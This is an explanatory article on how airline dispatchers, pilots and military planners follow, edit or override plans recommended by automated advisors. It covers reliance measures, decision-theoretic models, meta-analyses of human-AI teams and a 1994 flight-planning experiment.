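# How human planners respond to recommendations from an automated advisor

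## Planners, automated advisors and simulated operations centers

Airlines, air forces and emergency services direct much of their work from operations centers, where people plan routes and missions and assign scarce crews and vehicles. In some of these centers, software now recommends a plan before the person on duty has made one. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have examined how planners respond to such recommendations and whether the recommendations improve their plans.

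On October 13, 2012, NASA was testing a program called Dynamic Weather Routes at the American Airlines operations center in Fort Worth. The program searched for flights with large bends in their planned routes and looked for a shorter way past the storms. That day it proposed that flight 1779, from Dallas/Fort Worth to Portland, fly through one extra waypoint to Grand Junction, Colorado, which could save 11.7 minutes. *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) describes how staff could respond to such a proposal. A coordinator opened the route on a map, checked it against the weather and the crowded sectors of airspace, moved a waypoint if that seemed necessary, and took a printout to the dispatcher, who plans and monitors flights from the ground. If the dispatcher agreed, the coordinator clicked "Accept". "Cancel" meant that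 the route might be acceptable later, and "Reject" meant that it was not acceptable at all and led to a short questionnaire about the reason.

The dispatcher in this scene is the *planner*, the person who chooses the plan. The program is the *advisor*, meaning any software that recommends a plan or an action to the planner. The planner can *follow* the advice (adopt the plan unchanged), *edit* it (adopt it with changes) or *override* it (reject it for another plan). Staying on the old route counts as an override, because the old route is also a plan. The "Cancel" button is harder to classify, because a planner who overrides a route now may follow it later.

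Dispatchers at some airlines now routinely work with an automated advisor. WLRN's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) describes dispatchers at Alaska Airlines who sit among as many as five screens while a program called Flyways AI suggests routes, though the dispatchers still make the decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has given the maker of Flyways an $875 million contract to build a related system for the national airspace.

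### Why a person keeps the final choice

In *human-in-the-loop planning*, software contributes but a person makes the final choice. In artificial intelligence, a "planner" is usually a program, but *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) points out that in its setting the planners are people. To avoid confusion, software that generates plans is called a *planning program* here. *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020), which describes a planning program for fire chiefs, contrasts human-in-the-loop planning with earlier systems in which the program built the plan and people advised it.

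The main technical reason for leaving the choice with a person is that a program plans with an incomplete model of the world. *Brittleness* is the failure that results when a situation arises that the designers did not model. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes route-finding software that treated weather forecasts as fact, so it could send an aircraft close to a storm based on a forecast that an experienced pilot would doubt. But the planner's information can be incomplete too. Grover and colleagues observe that the person and the program may each have information that the other lacks. A sound suggestion can look poor to a planner who lacks the program's information, so disagreement alone does not show which of them is mistaken.

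The other reason is that a dispatcher who follows the software's suggested route is still responsible for the plan. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the dispatcher and the pilot in command jointly responsible for planning a domestic flight before departure. The dispatcher must also cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely. Under *Responsibility for dispatch release*, another section of the code, the two sign the release only if both believe the flight is safe.

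Commercial and labor considerations also favor keeping a person in the loop, so a person's presence does not by itself prove that anyone has found their judgment necessary. The science journalist Karen Kwon reports in *Aerospace America* that the head of the company behind Flyways believes assistance within an existing process needs no extra FAA oversight. Alaska Airlines assured its dispatchers' union from the start that the program would not take their jobs.

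### Forms of help

The simplest advisors only *display information* and don't propose a finished plan. An Alaska Airlines executive told Kwon that before Flyways, a dispatcher might flip through 19 browser tabs to piece together wind, weather and traffic. Software that puts all of this on one map changes the dispatcher's job even if it recommends nothing.

A *warning* goes further, because the software has to judge that something is wrong. In the firefighting example of Vadlamudi and colleagues, the software alerts the commander that the fire calls for large engines and that too few are available. The commander still has to work out what to do. An advisor can also *criticize the planner's own plan*. The planner drafts first, and the program then looks for steps that cannot work or calculates the draft's consequences. The simplest version of Layton and colleagues' software worked roughly this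 way, with the pilot sketching a route on the map and the computer filling in the fuel, arrival times and recommended altitudes.

In the remaining forms, the software supplies the candidates. It may *offer several options*. *Deploying an Intelligent Pairing Assistant for Air Operation Centers*, by Ludwig, Presnell and colleagues, describes a tool that US Air Force planners use to find an aircraft, already scheduled to fly, that could also carry out a reconnaissance request. A table compares the possible missions by fuel, extra minutes and similar measures. The software may instead *recommend one plan*, as the program in Fort Worth did.

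These last two forms overlap. Users of the Air Force tool expected the best mission at the top of the table, but they disagreed about which attributes made a mission best, so the developers chose a default order as a compromise. Sorting the table in that order comes close to recommending the mission in the first row.

The timing of advice matters as well as its content. Two of the three versions that Layton and colleagues built could search for a route. In one, the pilot had to request a route after setting limits on turbulence and precipitation. In the other, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original. A pilot who receives an automatic suggestion may see an answer before thinking about the problem, so designers treat unrequested help, which Grover and colleagues call *proactive*, as a separate choice.

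Advisors also differ in *transparency*, or how much they show of their goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. In the Air Force tool, planners can point at a cell in the table to see how the software arrived at the value. All these differences make experiments hard to compare, and a finding about warnings may not hold for finished plans. According to the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), individual studies tend to examine only a few elements of assistance, and the studies are spread across many domains.

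### How planning differs from classification

Many experiments on automated advice use classification tasks, in which participants assign each case to a category. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 judgments about whether a pair of aircraft would come too close to each other. Every case had one correct answer, which the experimenters knew. Choosing a plan is a different task, so results from classification tasks may not fully apply to it.

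The most obvious difference is the number of acceptable answers. A pilot who decides to pass north of a storm can choose from a very large number of specific routes, too many for any planner to inspect. A recommendation can therefore introduce a route the planner had not considered, or draw attention away from routes the planner would otherwise have found, as well as influence a choice between two known answers.

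Plans also differ in how good they are. One route may burn slightly more fuel than another and still be usable, while a third leaves the aircraft short of fuel. The same route is seldom best for fuel, punctuality, passenger comfort and distance from the weather, so two competent dispatchers can prefer different plans without either having made an error. Ludwig and colleagues, after working with numerous Air Force experts, called planning "very much an art form". An experimenter must therefore decide whose priorities to apply before labeling a recommended plan "right" or "wrong".

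Finally, feedback is late and incomplete. The dispatcher learns how a reroute turned out only after the aircraft has passed the storm, and nobody flies the rejected route for comparison. If the storm weakens, a reckless plan may succeed and a careful one may look wasteful, so it makes sense to judge a choice by what the planner could have known at the time. For the same reasons, planners in real centers have few clear opportunities to learn how good their advisor is.

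### The scripted advisor

A *simulated operations center* is a laboratory version of a workplace from which people direct flights, missions or emergency response. Researchers build one when they want more control than a working center allows. It can be simple, as long as the participant has a plan to make, the data to make it with, and an advisor. Layton and colleagues' flight-planning test bed ran on one Macintosh with two monitors. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* reports an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers in place of the original pilots.

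The advisor may be a working planning program, or it may follow a script. Scripted advisors borrow from psychology, where a *confederate* is an actor who secretly works for the experimenter while posing as another participant. According to a sample debriefing from JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, the confederate's purpose is to make the situation feel real and to behave similarly toward every participant. Here, an *automated confederate* is a software advisor whose recommendations the experimenter has scripted to be right or wrong on chosen occasions.

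The term "automated confederate" is not established in this literature. Researchers more often use *simulated* aid or simulated AI, or *Wizard of Oz* study, in which a hidden person operates a system that participants believe is autonomous. These labels overlap but are not identical. In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (2023), the hidden "wizard" watched the analyst's screen and chose suggestions from a predefined list, so a person still judged what to send and when. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, comes closer to an automated confederate, because a hidden assistant played prerecorded answers in a robotic voice and in a fixed order. Neither study involved planning in an operations center, but the method is the same, and it is common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people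 use AI advice and classed the AI in seven of them as simulated.

The main advantage of a script is control over the advisor's errors. Suppose an advisor is right nine times in ten and a session has time for four planning cases, as in Layton and colleagues' study. If the errors fall at random, about two participants in three will never see a wrong recommendation (0.9 to the fourth power is 0.66), and the experimenter will learn little about how people handle one. With a script, every participant meets the same bad plan at the same point. A script can also stand in for software that does not exist yet. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), hired people played a conversational assistant so that the findings would still apply as real models improve.

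Layton and colleagues took a middle course. They used a working route-finder but picked one storm for which they knew its suggestion would be poor. The error therefore came from a real program, but the researchers could still control when planners encountered it.

What participants hear about the advisor is part of the experiment. In the study of moral decisions, they heard that an autonomous AI was analyzing the same material, and learned the truth in a debriefing. Other experimenters state the advisor's accuracy. In *Is it auto or manual?*, Liang, Donkin and Newell told participants in a classification task with moving dots that the algorithm would be right 70% of the time. The pilots who received an unrequested route heard which limits the computer had applied (no turbulence, no precipitation). They were also told, "You may accept either of these plans or develop your own." Without such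 explicit permission to override the advisor, an experiment may measure obedience to the experimenter as well as reliance on the advisor.

Scripting an advisor has drawbacks, and they are greater in planning studies than in classification studies. Planners move a waypoint or relax a limit to see what happens. A working program can respond to any such change, but a script covers only the ones its writer foresaw. Scripted errors are also artificial. Real programs tend to fail in patterns, such as treating every forecast as accurate, and a planner who works with one for months can learn its weaknesses. If the experimenter scatters errors at random, there is no pattern to learn. A fixed script also doesn't adapt to its users, whereas Flyways prompts dispatchers to say why they dismissed a suggestion and adjusts to their answers, as Kwon describes. A scripted advisor can show whether people notice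 a bad plan of a given kind, but not how often a particular program would produce one.

### Right and wrong advice, followed or rejected

Once the experimenter has settled which recommendations are right, each decision to follow or override falls into one of four cells.

| | Planner follows | Planner overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Justified reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Justified override |

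*Over-reliance* is following advice that the planner should have rejected, and *under-reliance* is rejecting advice that the planner should have followed. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. In a two-way classification task, a participant who rejects the wrong answer is left with the right one, but a planner who rejects a bad route still has to find a good one and may choose something worse. Edits are even harder to classify, because a change can repair a bad plan, leave its fault in place or spoil a sound one.

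The *compliance rate* is the share of recommendations that planners follow. It needs to be reported separately for right and wrong advice where the data allow, because a single rate doesn't show which recommendations planners reject. Suppose one of ten recommendations is wrong. A planner who rejects only that one and a planner who rejects only a right one both have a compliance rate of 90%, even though the second followed wrong advice.

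*Reliance* is what planners do with advice, while *trust* is their attitude to the advisor, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. The two can differ. For example, a dispatcher with twenty flights to route and no time to check may rely on software she does not much trust.

Two other tendencies may lie behind the errors in the table. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. It can produce errors of commission, in which the person acts on a wrong recommendation (the NASA report *Automation* counts errors of this kind), and errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because no alert pointed to it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative. An experimenter cannot infer either tendency from the outcome alone and also needs to know what the planner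 looked at and considered before choosing. For example, a pilot may study every chart and still accept a poor route because the charts lacked the decisive fact, which is over-reliance without automation bias. Another pilot may reject a good route because of a mistake in calculating fuel, without any dislike of algorithms.

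## When a planner should follow advice, and how following is measured

To call a decision over-reliance or under-reliance, an experimenter needs a standard for what the planner should have done at the time. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, supplies one. A plan can turn out in several ways, and each outcome has a loss, which may be money, delay or danger. The plan's *expected loss* is the average of those losses, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A planner should follow the advised plan when its expected loss, given what the planner can see, is no greater than the expected loss of the planner's own plan plus the cost of making it:

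E[loss of advised plan | *I*] ≤ E[loss of own plan | *I*] + *c*

Here *I* is everything the planner can see, including the program's recommendation of this plan and what the planner knows about the program's record, and *c* is the cost of making another plan.

Suppose a program recommends a route with a 10% chance of a diversion, and a diversion costs the airline $20,000. The expected loss is $2,000. The dispatcher thinks she could find a route with a 9% chance of a diversion, for an expected loss of $1,800, but the search would keep her from other flights, at an estimated cost of $400. She should follow the program, because its $2,000 is less than the $2,200 total for finding and using her own route, even though her own route would have been slightly better. If she has already drawn her route, the $400 has been spent either way, and she should use her own.

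The rule is harder to apply than this example suggests. A dispatcher who hasn't yet made a plan has to guess how good her own plan would be. She also has to decide how long to examine the advice, and examining it is worthwhile only if what she finds could change her choice.

### When a recommendation becomes the default

Under this rule, a recommendation matters only because it changes the planner's estimate of how each plan will turn out. In the model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), the recommendation also becomes a default, and departing from it carries a penalty. The recommendation can therefore change what people choose even if it doesn't change what they believe.

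The model's examples are judges and doctors, but it also fits a dispatcher choosing between a long route around a storm (the safe action) and a short route past its edge (the risky action). If the storm stays where it is, the long route wastes fuel, a loss of *a*. If the storm spreads, the short route leads to a diversion, a loss of *b*. If the probability that the storm spreads is *p*, the expected loss is *pb* for the short route and (1 − *p*)*a* for the long route, so the dispatcher should take the short route when *p* is at most *a*/(*a* + *b*). If a diversion costs four times as much as the wasted fuel, the threshold is 20%.

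McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal penalty, *k*, for making an error against the advice. If the program recommends the long route but the dispatcher chooses the short one and the storm spreads, her loss is *b* + *k* instead of *b*. Her threshold falls to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *k*). With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *k* = 5, it falls from 20% to 10%. A dispatcher who has taken the recommendation into account and puts the chance of a spreading storm at 15% would choose the short route without the penalty and the long route with it, though her estimate is the same. In the model, a penalty for being too cautious when the program recommended the riskier option likewise makes people accept more risk.

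The institution can impose the penalty, for example by auditing overrides or blaming the decision-maker when an override fails. The penalty can also come from *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, if people measure losses relative to the recommended action. In both cases the decision-maker follows too often and makes less use of what only she knows. The dispatcher above may have had a good reason to doubt the forecast, but her doubt did not affect the route.

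As a remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the program give a recommendation less often if people are reluctant to override it, and that it sometimes answer "don't know". The planner then learns that the case is close, and she has no default to override.

This theoretical result covers a choice between two actions, but planners in an operations center have many more. The penalty in the model can only increase adherence, so the model can explain over-reliance but not the rejection of good advice. Some evidence from outside planning suggests that recommendations affect more than beliefs. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Albright, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions. To test for this effect among planners, an experimenter would need to record their estimates as well as their choices, because planners could comply often either because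 the advice persuaded them or because they saw a penalty for departing from it.

### How much overriding helps

Whatever leads planners to follow or override advice, the effect on results depends on four quantities. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that are right, *f* the share of right recommendations that the planner rejects, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that the planner rejects, and *h* the chance that the planner's replacement plan works. Assume that advice, if followed, always works when it is right and always fails when it is wrong, and that *h* is the same whether the rejected advice was right or wrong.

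A case can then succeed in three ways. The planner follows right advice, with probability *r*(1 − *f*); or rejects right advice and replaces it with a plan that also works, with probability *rfh*; or rejects wrong advice and replaces it with a plan that works, with probability (1 − *r*)*dh*. The sum is the success rate of the team, meaning the planner and the advisor together:

Success = *r*[(1 − *f*) + *fh*] + (1 − *r*)*dh*

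A planner who always follows the advice succeeds at rate *r*. Overriding rescues a share (1 − *r*)*dh* of cases and spoils a share *rf*(1 − *h*), so it raises the success rate above *r* only if the first share is larger than the second.

The table shows five planners who work with the same advisor, which is right 80% of the time (*r* = 0.8). Each planner's replacement plans work 70% of the time (*h* = 0.7).

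| Planner | Right advice rejected (*f*) | Wrong advice rejected (*d*) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Always overrides | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Discerning | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.846 |
| Undiscerning | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.756 |
| Perfect judge of advice | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |

By overriding advice, the discerning planner turns failure into success in 7% of cases and success into failure in 2.4%, a net gain of 4.6 points over always following. The undiscerning planner does so in 2.8% and 7.2% of cases respectively, and would do better never to override. Even a planner who judges advice perfectly fails in 6% of cases because the replacement plan doesn't work.

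With these values of *r* and *h*, overriding improves on always following only if a planner rejects wrong advice at more than 1.7 times the rate at which she rejects right advice. This threshold rises steeply as the advisor improves, reaching 8.1 when the advisor is right 95% of the time. The discerning planner's ratio is 5, so with the better advisor she achieves 0.939, compared with the 0.95 she would get by always following, even though her ability to tell right advice from wrong has not changed.

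Real plans don't fit these assumptions very well. Following wrong advice doesn't always lead to failure. A route that ignores a storm may still work if the storm weakens or the crew changes course in flight. A replacement plan may also be less likely to work when the advice was wrong, because a case the program gets wrong may be hard for the planner too. The discerning planner beats automatic following only if her replacements for wrong advice work at least 24% of the time. Brittleness in the program can instead make wrong advice easier to replace. If the program fails because nobody told it about a closed runway, a dispatcher who knows of the closure may find the repair easy.

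The formula also treats every failure as equally bad. A dispatcher may reject several slightly slow routes for no good reason but catch the one that would have left an aircraft short of fuel. Her success rate could then be lower than the program's even though her expected loss is also lower. The formula doesn't account for edits unless the experimenter treats them as overrides, which puts a moved waypoint in the same category as a completely new route. It also leaves out the time that overriding takes, *c* in the decision rule, although an extra ten minutes spent on one flight may delay the planning of the next.

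### What the measures show and hide

Researchers rarely observe *f*, *d* and *h* directly. They use various measures, several of which require the participant to answer both before and after seeing the advice.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Overall compliance | Share of all recommendations that the person follows |
| Compliance on wrong advice | Share of wrong recommendations that the person follows |
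| Switching | Where the first answer differed from the advice, share of cases in which the person changed to the advised answer |
| Relative AI reliance | Where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, share of cases in which the person switched to the advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, share of cases in which the person kept the first answer |
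| Weight of advice | Distance moved from the first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two |
| Trust questionnaire | Ratings of statements about the advisor |

*Overall compliance* can be the same for planners with different success rates. The discerning planner follows 82% of recommendations. So does a planner who rejects 20% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice, but that planner's success rate is 0.766 instead of 0.846. Overall compliance also counts cases where the planner chose the recommended route without being influenced by the recommendation.

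*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports several of these measures for the same people, which shows how much information is missing from the overall rate. The tasks were classification, not planning. In one, participants read 50 profiles of people from US census data and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each prediction, they saw an algorithm's prediction with a short explanation and answered again. The algorithm was right in 35 of the 50 cases.

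Among the 30 people advised by a single algorithm, 86% of final answers agreed with it, although it was right only 70% of the time. Their final accuracy was 70.6%. Because the task had two possible answers, these figures imply that people agreed with about 11 of the algorithm's 15 wrong predictions. Some of those were mistakes they had already made on their own. But when their first answer was right and the algorithm was wrong, they kept the right answer only about half the time (a relative self-reliance of 0.49).

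Another group predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Their agreement with the algorithm was similar, at 80%, but their relative AI reliance was only 0.36, compared with 0.59 in the income task, and their relative self-reliance was 0.73. They were better than the income group at resisting wrong advice and worse at accepting right advice. The agreement rates alone would not have shown most of this difference.

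*Compliance on wrong advice* measures over-reliance more directly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no clear sign that explanations helped people spot errors. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. This measure also has a weakness, since a planner who rejects all advice gets a perfect score.

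*Switching* excludes coincidental agreement, because it counts only cases in which the person and the advisor first disagreed. It doesn't show whether the switch improved the plan. It also doesn't prove that the advice caused the switch, since some people would revise a plan on a second look anyway. A comparison group that gets a second look without the advice can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of looking again.

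Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Planners who have drawn their own route have already done the work of planning, so saving that effort is no longer a reason to follow the advice. They may also feel committed to what they drew. The switching rate from a two-step experiment may therefore not predict what a dispatcher will do when a suggested route is already on her screen before she starts planning.

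*Relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance* take into account whether switching to the advice was correct. Both should be reported, because the same design can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that included examples with other kinds. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with examples than with explanations based on features of the case. Relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The ranges are so wide that either effect could be trivial or large, but the effects are in opposite directions. Reporting only relative AI reliance would have made the examples look beneficial and left out the fall in relative self-reliance.

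The two relative measures also leave out planning disagreements in which both plans work or both fail. These can't arise in a two-way classification task, where one party must be right if the two disagree, but a dispatcher's draft and the program's route can differ and both be flyable, or both run into the storm. Such disagreements may be most of the cases in an operations center.

*Weight of advice* suits numerical estimates. If a dispatcher first allows 40 minutes of reserve fuel, the program advises 60 and she settles on 50, she has moved halfway to the advice and the weight is 0.5. The weight doesn't measure whether 60 was a good number. An average of 0.5 can also mean either that everyone moved halfway or that half the group adopted the advice and half ignored it. The measure has no meaning for most plans. For example, the midpoint between a route north of a storm and a route south of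 it goes through the storm.

*Trust questionnaires* take little effort to run and don't require anyone to define right advice, but people's answers only weakly predict what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on the AI tended to follow it more, but the correlation was 0.425, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed. People who used the underlying evidence to decide reported lower reliance on the system, so a low score may come from a participant who is checking carefully. Tsuchiya and Baba asked people whether the AI had put pressure on them, and found that the answers correlated significantly with how often people switched in only one of nine groups.

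### Who takes part in these studies

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, and most were very different from work in an operations center. In 20 of them, participants were novices, mostly crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay online. The studies averaged about 309 participants, far more than most studies of working dispatchers could recruit, but about half of the papers listed the use of laypeople or unfamiliar tasks as a limitation. Twenty used the two-step procedure, in which participants give a first answer before seeing the advice. Seven (32%) used simulated AI, and Raees and Papangelis warn that such systems may not reproduce how a real one behaves or how people respond to it.

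The tasks included judging hotel reviews, identifying birds and approving loans. Trip planning appeared once, and completing a maze is perhaps the next closest to choosing a route. Most of the studies looked at single interactions, so they provide little evidence about planners who have used the same program for a year. The review also found little research on people who can change or contest the advice, although editing is an ordinary response to a suggested route.

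Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance (accepting bad advice), but only eight reported under-reliance (rejecting good advice). If an advisor is right 80% of the time, a planner has four chances to reject good advice for every chance to accept bad advice. Measuring mostly over-reliance can therefore make overriding the advisor look more valuable than it is.

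### Whether teams beat their better member

In the worked example, the undiscerning planner succeeds in 75.6% of cases, which is better than she would do alone (70%) but worse than the advisor would do alone (80%). A large body of experiments shows the same pattern on average.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The team shows *augmentation* if it does better than people alone, and *synergy* if it does better than people or the AI, whichever does better alone. The analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

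Human-AI teams performed better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64, a medium to large effect. They performed worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, as is usual in human-in-the-loop planning.

When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). The analysis illustrates this with one research group's experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different classification tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right about 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the team 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the team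 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the advice. In the formula, a higher *h* would then go with a lower *f* and a higher *d*.

The hotel reviews also show how hard the better-member test is to pass. When there are only two answers, a person who rejects the AI's advice is right only if the AI is wrong. For the team to match an AI that is right 73% of the time, people would have to reject its wrong answers at 2.7 times the rate of its right ones, which they didn't do.

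It is unclear where planning falls in these results. Teams did worse than their better member in decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, in which people produced something open-ended, *g* was 0.19, but only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks and the estimate was not clearly different from zero. An Air Force planner who picks a mission from a table is doing a decision task, whereas a dispatcher who draws a new route is doing something closer to a creation task. Results also varied greatly among the experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of how teams will do with any particular tool.

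Beating the better member is not always the relevant test, either. An airline can't legally hand a domestic release to the software, so augmentation, meaning that the pair beats the human alone, may matter more to it than synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a person who catches rare but very serious errors may be worth including even if average accuracy falls somewhat.

One objection is that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study consisted of one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was correct. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly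 different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI provided explanations, with synergy at −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it.

The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and none of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so some other feature of the studies may account for the difference. If Berger and colleagues are right, the 2024 average underestimates what teams could achieve. Even so, that would be of limited help to planners, who seldom get such clear feedback.

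In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) follow up their 2024 analysis by examining whether the results differ with newer AI. They cover only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. As of October 26, 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, allowed the second comparison. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks that gap to −0.20, so there is no firm basis for saying that teams now do worse on this comparison than in the earlier analysis.

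AI agents searched for and screened the papers and extracted the numbers for this analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures deserve more caution than those from 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded rule-based decision aids and Wizard of Oz studies, which leaves out many conventional planning programs and scripted advisors.

Both analyses suggest dividing the work instead of having the person and the AI each solve the whole problem. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average synergy was positive (0.22) but far from conclusive. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI had divided the work, but it compared different studies and was not a controlled test. An early example is the simplest version of Layton and colleagues' flight-planning software, which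 left the route to the pilot and the calculations to the computer.

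## Experiments on how a suggested plan changes the planner's search

In a 1994 experiment, Layton and colleagues compared three versions of a route-planning program, one of which left the route to the pilot. All 30 pilots had the same map, weather data and fuel calculations, but the versions differed in whether and when the program proposed a route. The experiment therefore shows how a suggested route affects a pilot's own search, both when the suggestion is sound and when it is poor.

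### Three versions of one program

Ten pilots (the *sketching group*) had to draw every route themselves by clicking on successive waypoints along the jet routes, the established airways between them. Another ten (the *request group*) could also ask the program for the shortest route within limits they set. The last ten (the *automatic group*) had both tools and started each case with a suggested route on the map.

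The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups and spent about an hour and a half training each one. Every pilot then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. In each case, the aircraft had recently taken off and there were thunderstorms ahead. The pilot could display up to four routes, compare their arrival times, fuel and distance, and switch between the current weather and a one-hour forecast.

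The researchers recorded each pilot's final choice, which displays he opened, and whether he worked out routes of more than one class. Routes north of a storm are one class and routes south of it are another, so a pilot who drew three northern routes had explored only one class. Each figure in the table is out of ten pilots.

| Case | What pilots did | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
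| 1 | Chose the program's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | Explored more than one class | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Went north, the better side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | Explored more than one class | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Explored more than one class | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | Went north, the shorter side | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | Explored more than one class | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### When the suggestions were sound

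Case 1 was a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. A solid line of thunderstorms rose to 37,000 feet and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, so the pilot had to go around. All 30 pilots went north, but some left more room between their route and the storm than others. The program's route turned toward the destination early and passed close to the storm's forecast position. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program chose that one. Only two of the 10 sketchers did, and six stayed farther north. Chance alone would produce differences this large less than four times in a thousand.

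The think-aloud records suggest a reason. Sketchers built their routes one leg at a time, and at one waypoint they had to choose between turning toward the destination and continuing past the storm. To decide, they zoomed in on the map, saw how close the shorter leg came to the storm, and began to consider that the forecast might be wrong. One sketcher said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Most pilots with a finished route looked at it on the national map and never faced that choice. One pilot in the request group noted that the program's route was shorter and left plenty of fuel, and selected it without mentioning any doubt about the forecast.

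The difference seems to have come more from whether pilots had to make a decision with the data than from whether they had it on the screen. Every sketcher displayed the jet routes, while half of the automatic group never did. But nine of the ten pilots in the request group displayed them, and nine of the ten still took the program's route, so missing data can't fully explain the difference.

Layton and colleagues considered both the program's route and the wider ones reasonable. Sketching also had a drawback, because two sketchers left the original route too late and used more fuel. The researchers had not predicted that sketchers would choose wider routes in this case. They acknowledge that, as designers, they had overlooked the forecast's uncertainty much as the pilots in the automatic group did.

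In Case 2, the suggestion clearly helped. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, the pilot could pass north or south of a line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller, which made that side tempting. Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, that the two detours were nearly equal in length. There were tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. Four sketchers went south, compared with one pilot in the request group and none in the automatic group. Because of the winds, the southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel.

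Three of the sketchers never opened the wind display, so they didn't know about the headwinds. Seven of the ten pilots in the request group didn't open it either, but nine of the ten still went north. The program had proposed a route on the better side, so a pilot could skip the wind display and still do well. Skipping it would leave pilots exposed if the program proposed a poor route.

Exploring more did not guarantee a better choice. Eight sketchers drew routes on both sides of the storm, so at least two of the four who chose a southern route had also drawn a northern one.

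### When the suggestion was poor

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. The storms were scattered over a wide area, and some rose to 43,000 feet, far above the aircraft's limit. A route that avoided the storms near the start had to pass more severe ones later.

The program's default limits allowed no turbulence and no precipitation. Within those limits it found an eastern route that ran between two large, severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. The program treated forecasts as certain, and the gap would have been safe if they were. But summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two could have closed the gap. When a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, the program instead proposed a safer western route, which the researchers considered much more reasonable.

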